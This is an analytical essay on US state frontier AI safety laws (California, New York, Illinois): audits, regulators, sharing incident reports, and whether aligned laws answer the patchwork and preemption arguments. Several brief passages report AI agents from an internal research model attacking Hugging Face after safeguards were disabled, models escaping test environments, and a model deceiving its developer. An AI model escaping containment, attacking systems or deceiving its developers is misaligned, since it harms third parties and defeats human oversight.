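| Safety framework | California | The duty starts on January 1, 2028 |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | New York | The period always starts at reasonable belief, and reports also go to the attorney general |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | California | The developer must also tell the attorney general if it chooses its own schedule |
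| Summaries in transparency reports | Both | They must be machine-readable |
| Disclosure statement | New York | Developers renew it every year instead of every two years |
| Ban on local rules | California | It covers AI regulation generally, according to Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Independent audits | Neither | New |

The audits are the biggest addition. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-risk summaries and misleading statements. A company that becomes a large developer after that date gets 90 days before the duty applies. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

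The auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

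An audit of this kind tests whether a company has followed its own framework, not whether its model is safe, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. But if a developer uses one framework for all three states, the attorneys general of California and New York will be able to see from the published audit where the company departed from it. Each departure may also violate their own states' laws, so Illinois's audit requirement would make those laws easier to enforce without amending them.

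Illinois also introduced small differences by paraphrasing. A business that fine-tunes someone else's model can point to the words "has used, or intends to use" in the California and New York definitions of a frontier developer to argue that those laws don't cover it. Illinois omits those words. It refers instead to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in another definition, which counts the original training run. The business could still argue that it used very little computing power, but the Illinois wording supports that argument less.

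More states may follow. Illinois's bill passed almost unanimously, and the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that observers expected such laws to spread. So far they have spread slowly. When the American Enterprise Institute compared frontier AI laws in October 2026, it covered only California, New York and Illinois. It did not include Michigan or Massachusetts, where lawmakers have proposed similar legislation. The next state to act will have three texts to choose from, and copying one won't show that it has joined a single standard, because Illinois's law requires audits and California's does not.

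### New York's regulator gets to work

The DFS Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is still small. Spangler reported in September that its first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, who will be deputy director. Large developers can already register through the office's portal, and from January 1, 2027, they will need current disclosure statements in both New York and Illinois. A New York spokesperson would not say what action the state might take against companies that fail to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

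As of early December 2026, the office does not appear to have proposed any rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls its rulemaking authority "broad", but the office can use it mostly to add duties. Only the legislature can repeal the statute's duties or change its definitions.

Suppose the DFS office required a second report 30 days after each incident, explaining the cause and the developer's response. California's legislature would have to pass a bill to require the same, because Cal OES could not do so by regulation. A New York rule requiring machine-readable summaries would move the state's law closer to Illinois's and further from California's.

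New York can also influence companies' practices without adopting rules. A new research center at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital funding, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the DFS office review companies' safety frameworks, Chip Dispatch reports. The amended RAISE Act does not require the state to approve a framework, but a company might well revise its section on outside testing if it learned that New York's reviewers found it too vague. If the company used the same framework in California and Illinois, the revision would apply there too. Companies' practices could therefore stay uniform across states even if their legal duties diverged.

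The attorney general's new unit will develop policy proposals, according to EconoTimes, so the DFS office won't be the only New York agency suggesting changes. The attorney general has also begun to address the RAISE Act's lack of whistleblower provisions. In September her office publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development, Spangler reported. Unlike California's law, the portal doesn't protect them from retaliation.

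### California's review of its definitions

The California Department of Technology's first yearly review of SB 53's definitions is due by January 1, 2027, the day New York's law takes effect. The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, but SB 53 does not require it to keep California's definitions consistent with New York's.

A change to the computing threshold would affect alignment more than almost any new duty, because it would change which models the whole law covers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. If California adopted the EU threshold, the developer of a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would have to publish a transparency report for California, but not for New York or Illinois. If California raised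 its threshold to 10^27, New York and Illinois would still regulate models that California no longer covered.

The other two states will consider such questions later. New York's first annual report, with any recommended changes, is due a year after California's review, and Illinois's is due by January 1, 2029. The three legislatures could act on different evidence about a technology that had changed in the meantime.

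### Larger changes in both states

California's bigger proposals came from a separate process. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered experts to study an AI shutoff and independent audits but did not yet require either, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency consulted the experts and Cal OES, then published its recommendations in November. According to the Governor of California, the recommendations would replace much of SB 53's reliance on companies' own standards with mandatory state standards.

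New York's proposal is S10731, a bill its sponsors call the RAISE Act 2.0. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Jordan Wright introduced it in late October, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

| | California's recommendations | RAISE Act 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would be covered | All AI companies, for the baseline standards | Frontier developers that spent more than $1 billion on development over three years |
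| Outside checks | Independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment | Evaluation by examiners whom the state licenses |
| Emergency powers | The state could order an immediate shutdown | The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activity |
| AI that helps build its successors | The state could cap its development and use | Quarterly reports on automated research, and limits on computing power |

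The two proposals address the same problems but would not produce matching laws. New York's would not use the shared $500 million revenue test to decide who faces the new duties. A startup that had spent $2 billion on frontier models and had $10 million in revenue would face them, but would not be a "large frontier developer" in California or Illinois. The change would cover well-funded companies that have not released a product, and would bring back something like the spending test that New York dropped when it adopted California's text.

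The bill would also restore some of the enforcement power that New York gave up in March by letting the attorney general ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in the state. This differs from the deployment ban in the June 2025 bill, but it would give New York a way to stop a release.

Outside checks could cause friction even though all three states favor them. Newsom recently signed two laws that prepare for them in California: SB 813, which creates a framework for organizations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. New York would license its own examiners. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence". One firm might satisfy all three states, but its work would differ between them. An Illinois auditor checks compliance with the Act, while California's recommendations call for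 testing the models themselves.

Neither proposal is close to becoming law. New York's two-year legislative term ends in December 2026, so S10731's sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January unless lawmakers pass it in the last weeks of the year. Newsom leaves office in early January, and the next governor and the legislature will decide what to do with the recommendations.

### Why the laws may still stay close

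The laws resemble each other mainly because copying an existing law is easier than drafting a new one. The legislature gets definitions that companies and their lawyers already know, and supporters can tell skeptical members that another state has tried them. Copying does much less to keep the laws aligned afterward, because when one state amends its law, the others must find the time and votes to follow.

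Advocates carry ideas between the states, but that doesn't necessarily keep the rules the same. Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, was one of SB 53's official sponsors in California and now supports the RAISE Act 2.0 in New York. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, New York's sponsors, Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, said it showed that safeguards were "both necessary and possible" (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, 2025). They were using California's law to argue for a bill that went further.

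Companies have a clearer interest in uniformity because every difference between the laws adds to their costs. They are likely to press later states to copy an existing law without additions. But they can't be counted on to defend the shared text. OpenAI, which once opposed this kind of regulation in California, has since asked the state to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web. A company that already meets a stricter standard may want its competitors held to it too.

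Shared events may help keep the laws aligned as much as any of these. Both new proposals followed the attack on Hugging Face and other cases in which models escaped their test environments, and supporters of each proposal cite those incidents. That would explain why California and New York turned to shutdown powers and automated AI research within weeks of each other, even if officials did not coordinate.

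The two states appear to have acted in parallel without a binding agreement, and Hochul's "unified benchmark" described an aim. If the states wanted to bind themselves, they could use an interstate compact, an agreement that each member's legislature enacts and that no member can normally rewrite alone. Some compacts also need the consent of Congress. A Less binding option is for each state to promise to consult the other before changing a shared definition. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires such consultation.

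### Sharing confidential reports

Narayan proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a financial regulators' platform. This would connect the states' regulators without changing their statutes. New York is a natural place to start because its AI office is part of the department that supervises banks and insurers, whereas California's reports go to an emergency agency.

Narayan is especially concerned about models that companies have not released. AI companies often run more advanced models internally than they offer to the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were instances of an internal research model, and to test the agents' abilities, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block high-risk cyber activity. No transparency report would have covered that model before its release. A state would learn about it only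 from a summary of internal risks, an incident report or a whistleblower.

The states have different rules on passing such documents to other governments:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials may pass on | Incident reports and whistleblower reports | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Incident reports |
| Who may receive it | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies" | Other government bodies | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate State agencies" |
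| Risks to trade secrets and security | Officials must "strongly consider" them | Officials "may consider" them | Officials must "strongly consider" them |

New York's rule is the most permissive, and Narayan argues that the state could begin sharing without new legislation. The California and Illinois laws refer to "state agencies," which most naturally means a state's own agencies, especially in Illinois, where "State" is capitalized. Officials in those two states may therefore lack clear authority under these clauses to send a report to New York. If so, most of the information would flow from New York to them until their legislatures changed the rules.

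Some recipients would also gain more than others. Large developers already send their summaries of internal risks to California, so Cal OES might learn little from New York's copies. It could learn more from incident reports, because they reach New York sooner. In the earlier example of a model that deceives its developer, a copy from New York could give California up to 12 more days to respond. States with no frontier AI law would gain the most, since they receive no reports.

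Sharing reports could help regulators keep their interpretations of the two laws aligned. Regulators who regularly saw each other's reports would notice early if they disagreed about what counts as an incident, as they might over an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and could try to agree on a common reading. But they could not stop a legislature from adding an audit requirement or lowering a threshold.

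Companies would have reason to worry about confidentiality. Illinois has a public-records exemption for the summaries of internal risks that developers submit under the Illinois Act. If New York forwarded a summary submitted under its own law, Illinois might have to rely on a more general exemption to keep it secret. Developers that expected this could give New York less detail, so the states would need to settle how each will protect shared documents before exchanging any.

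## Does convergence answer the patchwork objection?

Critics of state AI laws often reduce the patchwork objection to the word "patchwork". Written out, it has four premises:

1. The states' rules differ.
2. Complying with several different rules costs developers much more than complying with any one of them.
3. The extra cost slows innovation, or helps large companies at the expense of small ones.
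4. The states can't or won't remove the differences themselves.

If all four are true, Congress has a good reason to replace the state laws with one national rule. New York's rewrite is relevant to each of them.

Three months before the rewrite, Thierer (2025) gave one of the fullest statements of the objection in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*. Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee that Congress had to prevent a "regulatory cacophony" of conflicting state policies. He counted more than 1,000 pending AI bills nationwide, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. He argued that barriers between states do unusual damage because AI systems become more valuable as more people use them, and that compliance work burdens small companies, which he called "Little Tech", the most. He wanted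 Congress to preempt state rules on frontier models before any others.

At the same hearing, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law made a stronger claim about conflict, arguing that a model trained to meet one state's requirements would differ from a model trained to meet another's, and that "labs cannot afford to conduct 50 different training runs" (*Kevin Frazier Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, 2025).

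The patchwork objection persisted after New York rewrote the RAISE Act. In October, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute commentary on Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed federal framework, that a federal law must preempt state laws because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Londono based this claim on the country's experience with other digital technologies. That experience may show that patchworks can be expensive, but it doesn't show that the current patchwork of state AI laws is expensive.

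### How much do the rules differ?

The two states' frontier safety rules now differ very little. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds that the two laws have "largely identical scope and core requirements". In a document on frontier AI regulation, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave New York's law a single paragraph. It noted the law's faster incident reports and more detailed frameworks, and said it would not discuss the law separately because the rest was so similar to California's.

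Illinois's law has not reduced this convergence much. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms of the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical, with Illinois's audits as the main addition.

Thierer's examples of confusing differences come from other kinds of AI law. He warned that the country could end up with dozens of definitions of "high risk" AI, or of a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision". Those terms come from laws on automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, of which Colorado's is the best known. The duties in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act depend chiefly on the terms "frontier model", "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", which both laws define in the same way.

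The remaining differences are mostly procedural, such as New York's shorter reporting deadline and its registration system. A developer can comply with both laws by following the stricter rule wherever they differ. The first premise is therefore true but weak, and the objection depends on how much the procedural differences cost developers.

### The cost of rules and the cost of differences

A company that complains about the cost of state AI laws may mean that regulation is expensive, or that inconsistent regulation is expensive. Only the second supports the patchwork objection. A single federal law with the same duties would cost companies nearly as much as SB 53.

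A hypothetical example shows how easily the two get mixed up. Suppose a large developer spends $5 million a year on the duties in SB 53. Being ready to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days costs it another $500,000, and New York's registration and fees come to $1 million. If a national law charged no fees, the developer's yearly costs would be:

| | Total cost | Saved by having one set of rules | Saved by having weaker rules |
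|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | $6.5 million | – | – |
| One national law with New York's deadline | $5.5 million | $1 million | $0 |
| One national law with California's deadline | $5 million | $1 million | $500,000 |
| No frontier AI law at all | $0 | $1 million | $5.5 million |

In the last row, preemption saves the developer $6.5 million, but 85% of that comes from abolishing the duties. Someone who thinks the duties are worthwhile would count only the remaining $1 million as a benefit. An estimate of the cost of state AI laws therefore measures the cost of the patchwork only if it subtracts the cost of the duties themselves.

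Published figures on the cost of the differences are hard to find. Thierer's testimony gives none. It cites two articles by Will Rinehart on what AI legislation might cost, but those date from March and September 2025, before New York rewrote its law, so they can't measure the cost of the differences that remain. A better estimate would come from asking developers what they spend on SB 53 now and how much their spending rises after January 1, 2027.

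Developers had already accepted part of the cost of even the shared duties. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The first of these policies appeared in September 2023, two years before California had a law. The companies had to adapt their policies to the statute and can no longer drop them quietly, but few of the largest developers had to start from nothing.

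The most expensive difference between state laws would be the one Frazier described, in which each state required a different model. Neither California nor New York has a rule that could require this, because neither state dictates what data developers use, how they train a model or what the model must refuse to do. A developer can train one model for both states and for Illinois.

The June 2025 bill came closer to what Frazier fears. If New York's attorney general had found that a model posed an "unreasonable risk", its developer might have had to retrain it or keep it out of the state. Frazier's argument is therefore much weaker against the final law.

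### One framework or several?

The two companies whose practice is clearest each use a single safety framework across states. If the differences between states mattered a great deal, developers would probably write a separate framework for each one.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a single compliance document meant to satisfy "various frontier AI laws". It serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach where that goes beyond the law.

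Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect and said the document would serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Anthropic, too, kept its older policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a voluntary statement of best practice. Both companies therefore maintain one document for legal duties and another for voluntary commitments, rather than a separate document for each state.

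OpenAI's document is especially good evidence because California's rules differ much more from the EU's than from New York's. The EU's rules start at a lower computing threshold and use the term "systemic risk" where SB 53 has "catastrophic risk". OpenAI uses "systemic" for both. It also lists harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections, which has no counterpart in the states' definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI calls its work on that risk exploratory. Having to assess a new category of risk is a real burden of differing rules, but New York's law doesn't add a category.

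This evidence has limits. Both companies published their frameworks before New York's law took effect, and either could still issue a supplement for New York in January. Two companies are also a small sample, although Brookings estimated that SB 53 covers only about five to eight. A shared document shows that writing for two states is manageable, but it doesn't show that dealing with two regulators is cheap.

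The *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) from Tech:NYC, an industry group, also credits the alignment with reducing the patchwork and giving companies that work across state lines clearer expectations "in the absence of federal action". Andrews wrote more cautiously that the alignment might lift "some perceived patchwork burdens" from major developers.

Tech:NYC had reason to praise the result, since it had asked New York to copy California. But it had also fought the June bill, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) lists it among the groups through which Meta opposed the RAISE Act. Meta was then calling for federal preemption, arguing that fragmented laws would make compliance harder. A group with such members had little to gain by saying that the states were solving the problem themselves, which makes its statement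 more believable, though it said only that the patchwork was shrinking.

Outside the industry, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) went further in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, concluding that developers were "not yet facing" the substantial extra burden that advocates of preemption had predicted for frontier AI. Their conclusion is reasonable, but they inferred it from comparing the text of the laws rather than measuring what companies spend, and they wrote in February, before Illinois added audits.

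Anthropic and OpenAI still want a federal law. Anthropic said one was needed "to ensure consistency across the country", and OpenAI's Chris Lehane praised the two state laws while calling a single national standard the best outcome. In these statements, neither company says that complying with both states' laws is hard. Anthropic has also proposed applying much of what SB 53 requires nationwide, so its main objection can't be the cost of the rules.

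A report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favors light regulation, also supports the kind of rule the states chose. Its author, John Bailey, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Bailey is judging whether these duties are worth having, which helps answer the complaint that regulation is expensive. But a supporter of transparency could still prefer one transparency law to three.

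### Small companies and slower innovation

Thierer's worry about small companies is sensible in general. He quoted the line that "paperwork favors the powerful". A large company can hire people to handle the paperwork, while a small one can't. The frontier laws mostly avoid this problem by exempting small companies from the paperwork.

Most of the compliance burden falls on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach" aimed at the developers of the most powerful and expensive models. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, cited the exemption for smaller companies as one of its merits.

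A startup that trains a frontier model still has a few duties, but it can publish the same page of basic facts for both states. A startup that builds a product on someone else's model usually has no duties under either law.

The objection is stronger for companies above the threshold. If New York charged every large developer the same $1 million fee, it would take 0.2% of revenue from a developer that takes in $500 million, but 0.002% from one that takes in $50 billion. Any other fixed cost, such as a lawyer who follows New York's rules, would also take a larger share of the smaller developer's revenue. Differences between states therefore favor the largest developers over medium-sized rivals, but the advantage is slight at these amounts. The DFS office could reduce it by basing the fee on revenue.

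It is harder to test whether the differences slow innovation. Neither state makes developers wait for permission to release a model, and registering or filing an extra report doesn't delay a release. The 72-hour deadline could take engineers away from fixing a problem to help report it, but that effect comes from the deadline itself, so a national law with the same deadline would have it too.

### Can the states remove the differences themselves?

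Thierer cited three Democratic governors in support of his case, including Hochul. He quoted her as saying, a week before the hearing, "it's hard when one state has a set of rules, another state does". She added that this was not a model for inspiring innovation. Three months later she used her power over the RAISE Act to make New York's rules match California's. Hochul agreed with Thierer that differing state rules were a problem, but her actions are evidence against his view that only Congress could fix it.

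Illinois then started from the same text. CSIS sees "signs of an emerging consensus" on frontier AI rules in the three laws and in similar bills from Michigan and Massachusetts. Phillips-Robins and Singer also cite a Utah bill. According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard and calls the process "reverse federalism".

The fourth premise is false as a claim about what states can do, but a weaker version is harder to dismiss. New York aligned its law under favorable conditions: the bill had not taken effect, the governor could threaten a veto, and the industry was asking for California's text. No state has yet amended a frontier AI law already in force to match another state's. Neither California's law nor New York's contains a mechanism to keep the two aligned, and both states are considering large changes.

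In his testimony, Thierer also proposed a standing working group to develop common definitions for subjects that Congress leaves to the states. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would run it. A group like that could also help keep the frontier laws aligned without preemption, although Thierer would rather have Congress preempt them.

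### If fifty states copied the same law

Defenders of preemption can reply that agreement among California, New York and Illinois is weak evidence of what the other 47 states will do, and that a developer has to plan for all of them.

The number of laws matters less than their content. If a fourth state copied California's text, developers could send it the framework they already have. Most of the cost of a safety framework comes from testing models and deciding on safeguards, which a company does once.

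But some burdens grow with each state that passes a law, even if the laws are identical, so convergence can't remove them. Suppose all fifty states adopted New York's law, each with its own office, and each charged a large developer $1 million a year. The developer would owe $50 million a year, or about 10% of its revenue if it was near the $500 million threshold. After a serious incident, it would also have 72 hours to file fifty reports containing the same four facts.

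The states are far from that extreme case. Only three had frontier AI laws by October 2026, and California charges no registration fee. States could also avoid most of the cost by accepting a copy of a report filed elsewhere or by sharing one filing system, but so far they have done neither. Still, the example shows that uniformity requires more than common wording. If many more states pass such laws, the overhead of complying with each one will become a stronger argument for a national law than the differences between them are.

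Thierer also made an opposing argument, that when one or two large states regulate, companies everywhere have to follow "the most aggressive regulatory baseline". George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center likewise expects many frontier developers to comply with the strictest common standard, and thinks the three states may shape national policy as a result.

If that is right, developers will follow one set of rules instead of fifty, and the remaining complaint is about who writes them. A company in Texas may reasonably resent California and New York setting its practices. Making the states' laws more alike does nothing to address that, and may make it worse. This complaint concerns the proper roles of Congress and the states, and should be raised as such rather than as an objection to a patchwork.

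### One text, several enforcers

Another reply is that identical laws still have separate regulators. A developer must report an incident to both Cal OES and the DFS office, and three attorneys general can investigate the same statement and could reach different conclusions.

Duplicate reports are the least serious part of the patchwork objection. Under OpenAI's framework, staff would investigate an incident, check whether it meets each applicable law's reporting criteria, and send the information to the right authorities by their deadlines. Where the laws define an incident in the same way, checking it against a second state's law should take little extra time.

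Complying with both laws takes longer if regulators read the same words differently, as they might over another attack like the one on Hugging Face. A cautious company would then report to New York whenever it was in doubt, which takes little work. A disagreement about safety frameworks would create more work, because companies would have to write theirs for the more demanding state. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, whose lead writer was Scott Singer, lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California makes as it begins implementing SB 53.

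Lawsuits are the most expensive possibility. A developer could have to defend the same disputed claim about its safeguards in several courts, and win in one but lose in another. Even companies that had done nothing wrong would have to pay lawyers to respond to investigations. Much of American consumer protection already works this way, though, and large technology companies are used to it. Preemption might not end it either. Congress can let state attorneys general enforce a federal law, as it has with children's online privacy, so a single set of rules could still have many enforcers.

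### The rest of state AI law

The best-supported reply is that frontier safety is only a small part of state AI law. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, counted 726 AI bills pending in the states in March. One in Hawaii would require companies that use AI to run programs against algorithmic discrimination. One in Minnesota would ban using certain consumer data to set individual prices. New York's alignment with California does not affect bills like these.

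*AI Policy Contagion*, from Thierer's own R Street Institute, argues that the AI patchwork "is actually several distinct patchworks", with rules on algorithmic pricing among them. IAPP's *The new frontier* finds that state AI bills have typically dealt with one or two kinds of harm at a time. A large AI company's legal department may have to handle rules on chatbots, hiring, pricing and deepfakes as well as catastrophic risk.

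The bill counts reflect how much state legislators want to do about AI, but they do not measure how much companies have to do. Many bills never pass, and a pending bill requires almost nothing of a developer beyond monitoring it. The totals also mix proposals that would affect every user of AI with ones that would affect a handful of laboratories.

Even if the patchworks in other areas of AI law are as bad as critics believe, they don't justify preempting frontier safety laws. A company struggling with five different rules on hiring software needs relief from those rules. Critics often fail to separate the two. beSpacific's *The Growing Risks of Fragmented State AI Laws*, a repost of a Center for Data Innovation article that Thierer cites, starts its list of problems for Congress to solve with bias audits and impact assessments. Leading the Future, the super PAC that campaigned against Alex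 Bores, called the June 2025 bill a clear example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws", according to Andrews. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, describes the Trump administration as defending preemption by citing laws such as Colorado's AI act and the RAISE Act, though the two have little in common.

Thierer's order of priorities has the same problem. His best examples of confusing differences come from laws on algorithmic discrimination, but he would have Congress first preempt frontier safety laws, where the states now agree most. His other reasons for that order, including federal officials' access to classified information, don't depend on a patchwork.

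States may not keep frontier safety separate from other AI issues. R Street reports that some are combining frontier model rules with child safety rules in single bills, partly to get around Trump's executive order. A developer could not comply with such a law just by sending the state its existing framework, because there would be no common template for the child safety rules. The more often states do this, the less companies will benefit from the agreement on frontier safety.

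### The version that survives

The patchwork objection to California's and New York's frontier safety laws is weak as the laws stand in December 2026. The laws differ, but the available evidence suggests that the differences add little to the cost of complying with a single law, and that added cost falls almost entirely on companies that can afford it. Opponents have better arguments, such as that the duties achieve too little or that the subject should be left to Congress.

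The objection is much stronger as a prediction. New York could easily match California because both laws mainly require disclosure, and one disclosure can serve many readers. Rules about the models themselves could conflict. If California set mandatory safety standards and New York's licensed examiners applied different ones, a model could pass in one state and fail in the other. Its developer might then have to change the model for everyone, withhold it from one state or build two versions. Frazier's warning about separate training runs would still be exaggerated, since companies can often adjust a model's safeguards without retraining it, but the kind of conflict it describes would be legally possible.

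## Do coordinated state laws weaken the case for preemption?

Besides objecting to a patchwork of state laws, supporters of federal preemption argue that frontier AI is a matter of national security, that federal agencies have more expertise than state ones, and that two states should not set the rules for a national market. These arguments would still apply if every state had copied SB 53 word for word.

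### National security and expertise

Federal officials already treat the most capable models as a national security matter. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, as it already did with Anthropic and OpenAI. CSIS also reports that in June the government used export controls to block people who aren't US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

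States could not have done most of this, because they don't control exports and their officials rarely have access to intelligence about how a hostile government might use a model. If state laws obstructed such work, Congress would have good reason to override them, even if those laws closely matched each other.

But the federal government took these steps while SB 53 was in force, which suggests that the law did not hinder them. A more realistic worry is that foreign spies could steal confidential information from the states. California's files will contain summaries of the dangers of unreleased models, and New York's will soon hold much the same information. Each state that copies the law adds another office that spies could target. Alignment therefore slightly strengthens the security argument for preemption on this point but does not otherwise affect it. Congress could address the problem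 by setting security rules for those offices, without preempting the reporting duties.

The expertise argument starts from a real gap between federal and state capacity. CAISI has agreements to test models from five leading developers, while New York's DFS office hired its first full-time employee only in September. It is reasonable to question why several small state offices should each interpret the same technical documents.

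The gap in expertise matters less for the current laws, because neither requires officials to decide whether a model is safe. The June 2025 bill would have required more expertise because it banned deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk", which New York's attorney general might have had to prove. Dropping that ban weakened the expertise argument, but matching California's definitions did not. The argument will become much stronger if California adopts mandatory safety standards or New York licenses its own examiners.

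Federal expertise also justifies displacing state rules only if a federal agency regulates in the states' place. Federal law bars states from regulating nuclear safety, but a federal commission licenses the reactors. President Trump created a program for reviewing AI models before release by executive order in June 2026, but it is voluntary. If Congress preempted the state laws and did nothing else, CAISI's experts would gain no new powers over developers.

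### Two states and a national market

Alignment strengthens the complaint that California and New York are governing a national market. About one American in six lives in those two states, but developers across the country will follow their rules. Now that their approaches are aligned, the two states can claim to have set the national standard, which neither could do while they differed.

How much a state law affects people in other states depends on what it requires. Texans can also read a safety framework published to comply with California's law, and the framework doesn't limit which models they can use. The deployment ban in New York's June 2025 bill might have kept some models from them.

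Congress can also take over the subject at any time. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a moratorium makes it hard to argue that the states took away a decision Congress wanted to make, though the vote did not endorse California's approach. The complaint is a good reason for Congress to decide who should regulate frontier AI, but Congress could still decide to leave the state laws in place.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

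Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, turn this complaint into a constitutional argument. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and backed a lobbying campaign against the RAISE Act. Their article appeared in September 2025, so the New York bill it criticizes is the June 2025 one. Its other main examples are a California bill on biased AI systems and Colorado's AI law, not SB 53.

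The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts have inferred that it also limits what states can do to that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. Perault and Ramaswamy divide it into three principles:

- A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states.
- A state may not burden interstate commerce in a way that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. Courts call this test *Pike* balancing, after a 1970 case.
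- A state may not regulate conduct that takes place entirely outside its borders.

They argue that the June 2025 bill raised problems under the second and third principles. The bill could have applied to a Washington State developer that never did business in New York, if another company deployed its model there. The developer of an open-source model can't prevent this. A developer also can't limit a safety protocol to one state, because the protocol describes the whole model. And because the leading AI companies offer free versions, they often have no price to raise to cover the cost.

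The main reply comes from *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. Most of that pork came from other states. The Court rejected the producers' claim that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. It also found the burden on producers insufficient to strike down the law, partly because they could change all their farms to comply, set some aside for California, or stop selling there.

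The doctrine survived *Ross*. Six justices wanted to keep *Pike* balancing, and four of them, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, gave much more weight to the producers' costs of $290 million to $348 million. In 2025, a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota drug-pricing law because the law controlled the price of sales outside the state.

New York's amended law should still be fairly safe. Even if eight large developers each spent $20 million a year complying, the total would be $160 million, little more than half the lower estimate in *Ross*. The law now places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it largely spares the startups that Perault and Ramaswamy want to protect, though they are right that an open-source developer can't leave New York as easily as a pork producer can leave California. SB 53 is slightly more exposed to a claim that it regulates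 out-of-state conduct, because it doesn't expressly require a link to California.

The article is less convincing on benefits. It claims that the June bill had no provision that strengthened protections against unsafe AI, but it also quotes the bill's requirement for "appropriate safeguards" and objects to its deployment ban. The claim fits the amended law better, because lawmakers removed both provisions. The amendments therefore lowered the law's costs but also reduced its safety benefits.

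Alignment mostly weakens the constitutional argument against the state laws. The article quotes the Supreme Court's warning about "economic Balkanization", but two states that require the same documents are not dividing the market. A challenger could respond that New Yorkers gain little from duties that California already imposes on the same companies. New York could reply by pointing to its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and its attorney general's power to sue.

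However, alignment could hurt the states in a free speech case. Perault and Ramaswamy point to rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, against laws requiring disclosures from social media companies. If that court struck down one of SB 53's disclosure duties, developers could cite the ruling to challenge the same wording in New York's law. New York is in a different circuit, so judges there would not have to follow it.

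None of this shows that Congress should preempt the state laws. Courts can strike them down without a new statute if they are unconstitutional, and Congress can override them for policy reasons even if they are constitutional.

### Nothing to fix, or a text ready to use?

Some people conclude from the similarity between the two state laws that Congress has little to fix, because developers can already follow one common standard. Others conclude that Congress has a text ready to use, so a national law would require little drafting, political argument or new work for companies.

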